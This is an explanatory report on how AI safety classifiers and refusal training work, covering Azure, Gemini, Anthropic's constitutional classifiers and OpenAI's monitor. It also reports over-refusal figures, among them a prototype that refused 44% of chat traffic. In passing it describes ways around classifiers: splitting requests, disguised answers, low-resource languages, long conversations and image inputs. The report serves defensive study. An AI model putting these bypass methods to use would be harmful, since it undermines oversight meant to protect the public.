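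The Gemini API's filters can block either the prompt or the answer, but Google says that the adjustable filters on Google Cloud check only answers. Google Cloud deployers who also want to screen prompts can use a separate product or have a small, cheap Gemini model check them against a written policy.

Deployers on Google Cloud can go without a filter by default, but turning a filter off also removes its ratings. To see the ratings without blocking anything, a deployer needs the "block none" setting, which may require permission because Google doesn't make it available to all users. Unlike OpenAI with its moderation endpoint, Google keeps the filter fixed for each released model, so a threshold that a deployer has tested should keep working until the deployer changes models.

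### One violent scene under each default

Suppose a studio uses a chat model to write a fantasy game scene in which a knight cuts off a bandit's arm. Assume that both platforms' classifiers would rate the severity as medium, and that Google's would rate the probability as low. A low probability is plausible because Google has no category for violence itself. The closest category, dangerous content, covers material that promotes or enables harmful acts, and the scene does neither. Azure often rates fictional violence as low severity, but this scene is graphic enough to count as medium.

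| Service and setting | Rating that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Azure, default (medium) | severity | block |
| Azure, threshold raised to high | severity | pass |
| Gemini API, 2024 default (medium) | probability | pass |
| Gemini API or Google Cloud, current default (off) | none | pass |
| Google Cloud, medium, set in code with the default method | either | block |
| Google Cloud, medium, set in the web console | probability | pass |

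On Azure, the studio can fix this without approval by raising the violence threshold for answers to high and leaving the other categories at medium. If its prompts describe the injury in detail, it may also have to raise the violence threshold for prompts.

The change in Google's default doesn't affect this scene, because a low probability would have passed in 2024 too. If the bandit shouted abuse at the knight and the filter gave that a medium or high probability of being harassment, the 2024 default would have blocked the scene, but the current one would let it through.

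The last two rows could mislead a careful deployer. Google's web console uses only probability, so a studio could test the scene there at the medium threshold, see it pass, and then find that the same setting blocks it in the finished game.

### Who sets what

Google both develops Gemini and runs the platform that serves it. On Azure, Microsoft runs the filter for models that OpenAI trains. Google Cloud also hosts Anthropic's Claude. Google's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that Google checks images in requests for child sexual abuse material, while Anthropic supplies its own filters with the model. In all three cases, end users can change the settings only if the deployer builds that option into its product.

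| | OpenAI model on Azure | Gemini | Claude on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | OpenAI: refusal training | Google: refusal training and built-in protections | Anthropic: refusal training and its own filters |
| Cloud platform | Microsoft: categories, severity definitions, default thresholds, approval to switch off | Google: categories, ratings, defaults, fixed filters, access to "block none" on Google Cloud | Google: check of images in requests |
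| Deployer | Thresholds, optional detectors, blocklists, asynchronous filtering | Whether to turn on the adjustable filters, and at what threshold | Any further checks it adds |
| End user | Only what the deployer offers | Only what the deployer offers | Only what the deployer offers |

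## How do classifiers against weapons and hacking misuse work?

The filters on Azure and Gemini cover many kinds of content, and a single miss usually does limited harm. Classifiers against weapons and hacking misuse cover only a few subjects, but they have to withstand people who spend days looking for a way past them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described how they designed these classifiers in some detail.

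Anthropic built the first version of its classifiers, from January 2025, to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that universal jailbreaks matter most because an untrained person who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers at many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. A jailbreak that works on one question in ten would be of little use to that person.

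### From written rules to training data

The constitution for chemical weapons consists of a harmful list and a harmless list. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless list essential for keeping wrong refusals down. They turn the lists into training data as follows:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has had no training to refuse, writes questions that span the categories in the constitution. An ordinary chat model would decline to write many of them.
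2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to each question. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. The team varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too.
4. A model that has been given descriptions of known jailbreaks invents new ones, including attacks that unfold over several messages.
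5. The team adds a pool of harmless examples, which it gets from contractors and not from users' conversations.

Developers then train two language models on this data, one as the input classifier and one as the output classifier. The input classifier also learns to block messages in which a user tries to set up a code with the chat model, because the output classifier in this design receives only the answer.

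### Scoring an unfinished answer

The output classifier is harder to train. Each training answer has a single label for its whole length, but in use the classifier has to judge an answer from its opening words. Sharma and colleagues therefore penalize wrong scores at every token:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σₜ L(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the score after t tokens. L is the cross-entropy, which equals −ln(pₜ) for a harmful answer and −ln(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one, so a confident mistake raises the loss much more than an uncertain one. The next-token loss is the usual penalty for predicting text badly. Including it, with weight λ, makes overfitting less likely.

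A stopped answer stays stopped, however innocent the next sentence would have been. What matters in use is therefore the highest score so far, and training shifts gradually from the raw score at each token, sₜ, to the running maximum:

pₜ = (1 − ω) × sₜ + ω × max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω on the running maximum rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless answer gets raw scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.20 on its first four tokens. With a threshold of 0.6, the stream would stop at the third token. The fourth token adds a penalty of −ln(0.8), or 0.22, under the raw scores and −ln(0.3), or 1.20, under the running maximum. The running maximum therefore makes training do more to lower the third token's score, which would have cut off the answer. The team doesn't use the running maximum from the start because only the highest-scoring token would then provide a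 learning signal, which can make training unstable.

### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used it to guard the same model. They invited 405 people to break it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An answer counted if its score for relevant detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. The team estimates that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

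None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five, and the best tester reached six across all their reports. One report appeared to work on all ten questions, but the team found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier fired.

These results may overstate what the testers extracted, because many of the best reports did well by exploiting the grading, such as with very long answers. They may also understate what a determined attacker could get, because the bounty paid out for answers with half the detail, which gave testers little reason to look for anything better.

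Sharma and colleagues also used a simple model to estimate an attacker's chance of getting detailed answers to every step of a process. It assumes a 60% chance at each step, based on the best tester's result. If a process has ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The team calls the model illustrative. Real attackers can retry a failed step, so the protection is probably weaker than this estimate suggests.

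The prototype's main defect was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A classifier that blocks so many ordinary conversations should be hard to get past, so the bounty didn't settle whether a usable system could withstand attacks.

A sample of the testers' prompts gives some idea of how much each safeguard helped. About 16% of the prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training, and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low, probably because testers had reworded their questions so much that even an unguarded model often didn't give the harmful details.

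### A version that people could use

The next version covered only chemical weapons. For it, the team expanded the harmless list, chose new thresholds and switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within certain limits on false positives. The limits included at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

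This version raised the share of blocked jailbreaks from 14% to over 95% in Anthropic's automated test. The synthetic attacks included 5,681 that used techniques the team had kept out of the training data. NeuronFeed, a news aggregator, reports that the test used 10,000 attacks and that 4.4% still succeeded.

In exchange, the system used 23.7% more computing power and refused about 19 more conversations in a random sample of 5,000 from Claude.ai, a rise of 0.38 percentage points. Nineteen conversations are too few to estimate the increase precisely. The rise in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

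Unlike synthetic attacks, people can adapt to the system they face. Anthropic also ran a public challenge with eight levels, in which 339 active participants had more than 300,000 interactions with a guarded model. Four participants passed every level, one of them using what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. This is the only universal jailbreak Anthropic mentions in its later account of the system. Participants in the earlier bounty found none, but they were testing the prototype.

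### Checking the answer in context

Further testing exposed a weakness in using separate classifiers for the question and the answer. Cunningham and colleagues report that attackers could split a harmful request into pieces within a longer, harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it seemed innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the question.

Such tricks tend to make the chat model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but its score fell to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Someone who gets past the classifiers this way may therefore receive poor advice. But the gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, since it suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

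To fix this, the team replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the prompt alone, then checks the answer in batches of tokens, together with the conversation so far. It needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when it also received the answer. The exchange classifier uses about 50% more compute than the old pair, because a Haiku-sized model now checks answers that a smaller model used to check.

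Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

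### Spending less on ordinary conversations

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running an expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. The next design, a two-stage cascade, therefore uses the large classifier only on exchanges that a small one has flagged. The average cost is:

cost per exchange = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the compute the small and large classifiers use per exchange, and e is the share of exchanges that reach the large one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one, and about 10% of exchanges reached the large one. If c₂ is 1 unit, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units per exchange, and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of it.

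The drawback is that the large classifier can't catch anything the small one lets through. In a hypothetical case where the small one flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the large one catches 97% of those, the cascade catches about 95%. The team therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests.

The cascade had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as the exchange classifier. No jailbreak from the bounty programme got answers to all the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. However, expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

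### Using the model's own activations

With more than three quarters of the cost in the first stage, the obvious saving was a cheaper first stage. When a chat model processes a token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. A linear probe turns these numbers into a score:

sₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. The value inside the brackets is the logit, which can be any number, and σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. Because the chat model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter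 version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

Anthropic made its probe more reliable than a basic one by changing the training in two ways. It averaged the logits over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag, and it changed how much each position counts towards the loss.

The second change deals with a problem in learning from whole-exchange labels. Imagine two answers that begin with the same harmless paragraph about fermentation, after which one turns into weapons instructions. The paragraph appears once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless", so ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5. Anthropic instead weights each position by how strongly the probe already suspects harm:

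weight at t = exp(zₜ ÷ τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(zₖ ÷ τ)

Here zₜ is the averaged logit, and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest values. Anthropic used τ = 1. If one position in the shared paragraph has a logit of −3 and one in the instructions has a logit of 3, the first gets about 0.25% of their combined weight and the second gets the rest. The probe can then give the paragraph a low score with hardly any penalty. In a harmless answer, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so the penalty is severe. That suits a streaming system, where a single flag can end an answer.

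On about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe let through fewer successful attacks than the cascade's small classifier and slightly more than its large one. It also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a serious problem if the probe made the final decision.

### Combining the probe and the classifier

In the final system, the probe monitors everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

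final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (a score of 0.88) and the classifier's is −1 (a score of 0.27). The final logit is 0.65 (a score of about 0.66). Whether the system refuses depends on the threshold.

Combining the probe with the classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, even though the two classifiers used more compute. The probe and the classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did, so each was more likely to make up for the other's mistakes. The team chose the weights for each pair using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

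From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges would have been refused. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

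### What the 40-fold saving refers to

Cunningham and colleagues give these results for the four designs, with the computing cost of the old pair of classifiers set to 100:

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
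| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure is a 40-fold reduction in compute, measured against the exchange classifier (150 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 43), which used the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is still about 29-fold. Some of it comes from newer models and better engineering. Updating the large classifier cut compute by a factor of three before any saving from the cascade. Another version of the abstract by Cunningham and colleagues gives the cascade's figures, a 5.4-fold reduction in compute and a 0.036% refusal rate.

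If the old pair of classifiers in the table added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chat model, as the 2025 system did, the final system would add about 0.8%. This estimate is rough because the 2025 system used a larger output classifier.

The old design also has two different refusal rates. Sharma and colleagues measured a 0.38% increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations. A later version of the same design, which Anthropic built for the 2026 comparison, refused only 0.073% of production traffic, even though it covered biological, nuclear and radiological weapons as well as chemical ones. Its thresholds probably explain much of the difference. The team set them to refuse only 0.1% of WildChat, whereas the 2025 limits allowed several times as many extra refusals.

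The size of the final system's reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Its refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than a baseline of 0.38%, but only about a third lower than one of 0.073%. It refuses somewhat more often than the cascade, so its main advantage over the cascade is that it uses less compute.

The final system's lower vulnerability rate is less certain, because it is based on a single discovery. At the old system's rate, testers would be expected to find about four high-risk vulnerabilities, but they could easily have found only one by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the bounty terms and some of the questions changed between tests.

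### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks only the topic. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI runs the same two-tier system on every conversation to cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. The first tier is a set of fast classifiers, some of which use the chat model's activations, like Anthropic's probe. If any classifier flags the content as related to one of these areas, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides where the answer belongs in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk.

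A student's question about how viruses enter cells should trigger the first tier because it is about biology, whereas Anthropic's first stage ideally lets it through because it is harmless. Recognizing a topic is presumably easier than recognizing danger, so a topic classifier can be small and still miss little, but a lot of harmless biology then has to go through the slower second check.

The monitor is deliberately stricter than the refusals OpenAI trains into the model. It also restricts some "dual-use" help, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus or searching for software vulnerabilities at scale. Vetted researchers can apply for programmes that relax some of these restrictions. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit, which defenders use to confirm that a flaw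 is real. With Daybreak Blue, the less restricted access for vetted defenders, it completed 92%.

OpenAI's red-teaming results are hard to compare with Anthropic's because the two companies define success differently. Four private organizations tested Astra's safeguards and were told which stage had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company says it has implemented mitigations.

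SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes BioTIER, an independent benchmark that checks whether a system refuses hazardous biology questions and answers harmless ones. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the questions that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly refused 4.7% of the harmless questions, up from about 1%. SecureBio and OpenAI may have different standards for what to refuse, so some of the hazardous questions that Astra answered may be ones that OpenAI allows.

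For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, SecureBio also tested versions with the biology classifiers switched off. In one set of tasks, the model was asked for help evading the screening that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. An early version without classifiers refused only 2.1% of these requests, while earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. Every version with the full safeguards blocked all of the requests, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI itself had seen jailbreak resistance get worse and had adjusted the model's refusals in response. The fix matters because some users will reach the model without all of its classifiers, either through a jailbreak or because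 OpenAI has granted them trusted access.

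## Which harms do classifiers catch that refusal training misses, and the reverse?

A classifier is built to detect only the harms in its policy, and the systems described so far have very different policies. Refusal training has no comparable list of categories, so a chat model may decline a request that no classifier was built to detect. It may also answer a request that a simple filter would have blocked.

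### What each system covers

In the table, "adjustable" means the deployer can change a category's threshold, ignore the category or remove it. "Always on" means an ordinary deployer can't do any of these, and "none" means the developer lists no such category. OpenAI's endpoint and Llama Guard only return a judgement, so everything they cover is adjustable.

| Harm area | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard 4 | Azure | Gemini | Anthropic's classifiers |
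|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable, on by default | adjustable, off by default | general category |
| Sexual content | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable, on by default | adjustable, off by default | general category |
| Self-harm | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable, on by default | no category of its own | general category |
| Violence | adjustable | adjustable | adjustable, on by default | no category of its own | general category |
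| Weapons | adjustable, under illicit content | adjustable | partly, under violence | always on, plus an adjustable filter | always on |
| Hacking | adjustable, under illicit content | adjustable, under non-violent crimes | none | always on, plus an adjustable filter | always on |
| Child safety | adjustable, text only | adjustable | blocked at every threshold | always on | general category |
| Privacy | none | adjustable | adjustable, off by default | always on for sensitive personal data | general category |
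| Copied text | none | adjustable, under intellectual property | adjustable, on by default | citation filter | general category |
| Building competing AI models | none | none | none | none | always on |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | none | none | none | none | always on |

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* names separate categories for hacking and biology. It groups the other harms from Anthropic's usage policy under "general harms" without listing them, so an outsider can't tell whether a classifier looks for hate speech, for example. Gemini's always-on protection against weapons and hacking may not be a classifier. Google's citation filter can stop an answer that seems to recite existing text. OpenAI's endpoint doesn't cover images of child sexual abuse, but the company offers approved organizations a separate classifier for them.

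### Rules that protect the developer

Two of Anthropic's categories mainly protect the company. One covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The other covers requests for the model to write out its internal reasoning in its answer, probably because competitors could train their own models on that text.

Neither kind of request is dangerous in the ordinary sense, so a model trained to be helpful has little reason to refuse, but a classifier can still enforce the rule. Deployers can break the reasoning rule by accident, for instance by telling the model to fill in a scratchpad before it answers. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for these blocks, so the deployer has to reword the prompt.

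Anthropic also charges for blocks in both categories, as it does for biology, even when the model has produced no output. It does so because it measures few false positives there. Blocks for hacking and general harms are free unless the model has already started to answer.

### Guard models and chat models on the same prompts

A classifier can miss harms that its policy covers. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 areas, and on 300 clearly harmless ones. The systems were guard models, moderation services, and ordinary chat models given a one-line instruction to label each prompt as harmful or not. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each of four systems flagged. GPT-5.2 is an OpenAI chat model from December 2025, and the Azure figures come from a single run of Microsoft's standalone moderation service.

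| Prompts | OpenAI's endpoint | Llama Guard 4 | Azure | GPT-5.2 as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 76 | 42 | 90 | 64 |
| Sexual content | 68 | 80 | 93 | 93 |
| Self-harm | 87 | 64 | 90 | 67 |
| Physical harm | 95 | 87 | 74 | 96 |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear threats | 88 | 77 | 51 | 99 |
| Hacking | 90 | 86 | 7 | over 99 |
| Harm to minors | 95 | 87 | 88 | 97 |
| Privacy | 46 | 69 | 13 | 93 |
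| Manipulation and fraud | 38 | 50 | 26 | 95 |
| All 11 harm areas | 74 | 70 | 53 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Azure's service was built for four subjects. On two of them, hate speech and self-harm, it beat GPT-5.2 by more than 20 points, but it missed nearly all the hacking requests. OpenAI's endpoint has no hacking category but caught 90% of those requests, presumably because its category for advice on lawbreaking covers them. It did poorly on privacy, for which it has no category, and on manipulation and fraud.

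The best classifier in the test was Qwen3Guard, a guard model with eight billion parameters, which flagged 95% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Which specific classifier a deployer chooses can therefore matter more than whether it is a guard model or a chat model.

Some systems flagged a larger share of harmful answers than of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 4 flagged 82% of the answers and 70% of the prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 92% and 65%. OpenAI's endpoint did slightly worse on answers, flagging 70% of them compared with 74% of prompts. The comparison is rough because the set of answers left out hate speech.

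### Recognizing harm and refusing it

GPT-5.2's figures measure how often it recognized harm when asked to look for it, not how often it would have refused. A chat model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked models to label prompts and, separately, to answer the same prompts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had labelled harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Both models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be more consistent.

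This gap is one reason to add a classifier. A chat model has to be helpful and stay in character while also judging whether to refuse, and a user can exploit any of these demands to get it to comply. A classifier only has to estimate harm. It applies the same policy to the fortieth message as to the first, and a sympathetic story affects its output only if the story changes that estimate.

A trained chat model does better than a classifier when the right response depends on the user's purpose. Suppose someone asks for help persuading an elderly father to replace his insulin with a herbal diet. The request contains no threats or mention of weapons, and most of the policies in the coverage table have no category for it. Llama Guard's "specialized advice" category might apply, but blocking the request would withhold the warning that the family needs. A good chat model can decline to write the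 persuasive message, explain that stopping insulin can be fatal, and suggest what to ask the father's doctor.

Mariaccia and colleagues found that nearly every system was bad at spotting harmful requests for expert advice. Llama Guard 4 caught 47% of them, more than any other system. The six chat models they used as classifiers caught between 3% and 30%. A chat model that doesn't label such a request as harmful may still answer it safely, but the study didn't measure this.

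### Languages other than English

Refusal training can fail badly in languages that are rare in the training data. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) put 100 harmful prompts to four small open models in English and in Somali:

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% |

These models are old, and the pattern is less clear in larger ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), when nothing suggested a test, Qwen3-32B refused 81% of harmful prompts in English and 64% in Kannada, an Indian language, while Gemma-3-27B refused 72% in English and 93% in Kannada. A model that understands a language poorly may refuse more of everything, so the higher figure isn't necessarily better for Kannada speakers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found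 that GPT-5.4-mini refused at least 97.4% of harmful prompts in all nine language combinations tested. But that study translated parts of its prompts into Spanish and Chinese, which both have plenty of training data.

Classifiers also miss more harmful content in some languages than in others. Llama Guard 4, for example, has lower recall outside English. Waibl and colleagues tested harmful prompts in less common languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The median chat model, used as a classifier, caught 80% of them. The median specialized jailbreak detector caught 17%, probably because these detectors look for signs of an attack, and a plain translation may contain none. The researchers didn't test Llama Guard or the other general guard models on these prompts.

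*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues that models often represent harm internally in low-resource languages but still don't refuse. If so, a classifier that uses the chat model's activations, like Anthropic's probe, could catch harmful requests that the model would answer. The paper tested a similar idea by training a classifier on activations and pushing the model towards refusal whenever the classifier detected harm. In most of Gemma's remaining failures, the classifier had missed the harm, while in most of Qwen's, it had detected the harm but the model answered anyway. Blocking the request outright whenever the classifier detected harm would have prevented that second kind of failure.

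### Long conversations

Most of these tests use a single message, which probably makes refusal training look better than it is. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) had a simulated user pursue a harmful goal through conversations of up to 101 messages. Several models gave fewer safe responses as the conversations went on, possibly because models tend to accommodate the user, so an early concession makes the next one easier. The study used Llama Guard 4 to judge whether responses were safe, so any weakness of that classifier in long conversations would distort the results.

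A classifier that checks each message alone, as Azure's does with user messages, isn't drawn into larger concessions as a conversation goes on, but it can miss a request that a user spreads over several messages. Reading the whole conversation doesn't guarantee that a classifier will catch such a request. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested guard models on human-written conversations and measured how often each scored a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. A small version of Llama Guard 3 did so 69.5% of the time and Qwen3Guard did so 99.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

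Even an inaccurate classifier can help a model whose refusals weaken during a conversation. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), which covers medical conversations, a classifier was right only 48.5% of the time, but its warnings reduced the rate of unsafe answers at the fourth turn by 52 percentage points. The classifier also flagged 45% of harmless questions, a rate that *MultiTurnPSB* describes as unacceptable for clinical use.

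### Do two layers multiply protection?

The benefit of a second layer depends on how far the two layers' failures overlap. If the model misses 2% of harmful requests and the classifier misses 5%, both miss 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% when the failures are independent, but up to 2% when they coincide. The general formula is:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the model missed)

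The number to multiply by is therefore the classifier's miss rate on the requests that the model would answer, not its overall miss rate, which is 5% in this example.

Multiplying failure rates gives the combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that ten such safeguards, each failing 10% of the time, would all fail together once in ten billion times. Even a small shared cause of failure can dominate the total, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) points out in its discussion of protecting particle detectors. If 0.5% of harmful requests are in a language that neither the model nor the classifier handles, at least 0.5% get past both, five times the 0.1% calculated above.

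Failures can also coincide because some requests are harder to judge, as *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) observes about AI models in general. Suppose 10% of harmful requests are subtle, and the model misses 20% of those while the classifier misses 50%. Both catch all the obvious ones. The overall miss rates are still 2% and 5%, but 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1% of harmful requests get past both systems. That is ten times the 0.1% expected if the failures were independent, even though neither system affects the other.

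*When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that guard models may also judge a harmful answer safe if it contains the wording of a refusal. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that chat models sometimes gave such mixed answers, with a warning followed by partial harmful instructions, in languages including Cantonese, Malay and Telugu.

Two studies report enough detail to compare the actual overlap with both extremes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on requests at several levels. At the level where the chat model refused least, it refused 307 requests and answered 340. Llama Guard 3 flagged 26% of the refused requests but only 4% of the answered ones, so about 14 of its roughly 93 flags caught requests the model answered. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* reports results for the same prompts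 with and without the classifier. The last three columns show the share of harmful requests that got past both layers, or would have.

| Classifier | Answered by the model alone | If failures were independent | Actual | If failures fully coincided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 52.6% | 45.0% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Jev | 73.2% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 3.1% |

Llama Guard 3's result is much closer to full overlap than to independence. Jev's is close to independence, but this is weak evidence. Jev let only 22 of the 720 harmful prompts through its input check, and it also checked some of the answers, which may have lowered the final figure. The chat model also refused so little that full overlap and independence would give results less than one percentage point apart.

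Constitutional classifiers provide better evidence that a classifier can catch what a model misses. The results of Anthropic's automated test imply that these classifiers stopped about 94% of the jailbreak attempts that Claude alone would have allowed. Anthropic had trained them on many kinds of jailbreak in one narrow subject, whereas Llama Guard 3 is a general filter. That may be why they overlapped less with the model's own refusals than Llama Guard 3 did.

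A classifier that uses the model's activations may share more of the model's failures. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) set the thresholds of several such monitors so that each flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, and found that they were no better than the model's own refusals at catching harmful prompts. This doesn't settle whether adding a monitor is worthwhile, because it could still catch harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse.

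Published results for a combined system can hide how little the classifier contributes. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted blocks and model refusals separately for a text classifier in front of two open models. When the harmful requests were disguised, the classifier blocked 28 to 30 out of 100, and the models refused another 34 to 44. The classifier blocked 98 when given the original, undisguised requests, which it wouldn't have in real use.

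When the requests arrived as images, the same classifier blocked none, because it reads only text. Some models refused most of these requests themselves, so the combined system still looked safe. Another model, Pixtral, answered 60% of them without a classifier and about as many with a text-only one. A classifier that could read images reduced this to 2%. An average over text prompts would never reveal the gap that the text-only classifier left. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking for such gaps by measuring how the model behaves without the classifier on each type of input.

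## Why do classifiers and trained models block different harmless requests?

Sharma and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 everyday chemistry queries from WildChat, and it refused 3.6% of them. Their chemical-weapons classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, or about 34 queries that the model would have answered, which nearly doubled the number left unanswered. A few of these 34 may have been harmful, and the test doesn't show how many of the queries that the model refused would also have triggered the classifiers.

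Classifiers and chat models both learn from examples, and both tend to block harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Their mistakes differ partly because they learn different rules. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers worked worse when they started from a version of Claude that already had refusal training, so they used a version without it. A model with refusal training might treat any discussion of explosives as harmful, whereas the classifiers' rules cover explosives only when they are connected with chemical weapons.

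### Words with two meanings

A developer describes building a support bot for a company in Brazil in *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. A customer wrote that the time clock had not registered some employees who had clocked in. Portuguese uses the same verb for clocking in and for beating someone. OpenAI's moderation endpoint gave the message a violence score of 0.356 and flagged it, so the bot blocked it. ChatGPT accepted the same message. The developer now blocks only messages that score above 0.5, which fixes this case but also lets through any harmful message that scores between OpenAI's cut-off and 0.5.

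Hawkes reports in *False positive* that the endpoint flagged "Is elimination the easiest method here?", a question about solving equations, for self-harm and violence. The result improved when Hawkes included the earlier part of the conversation, which a chat model normally already has.

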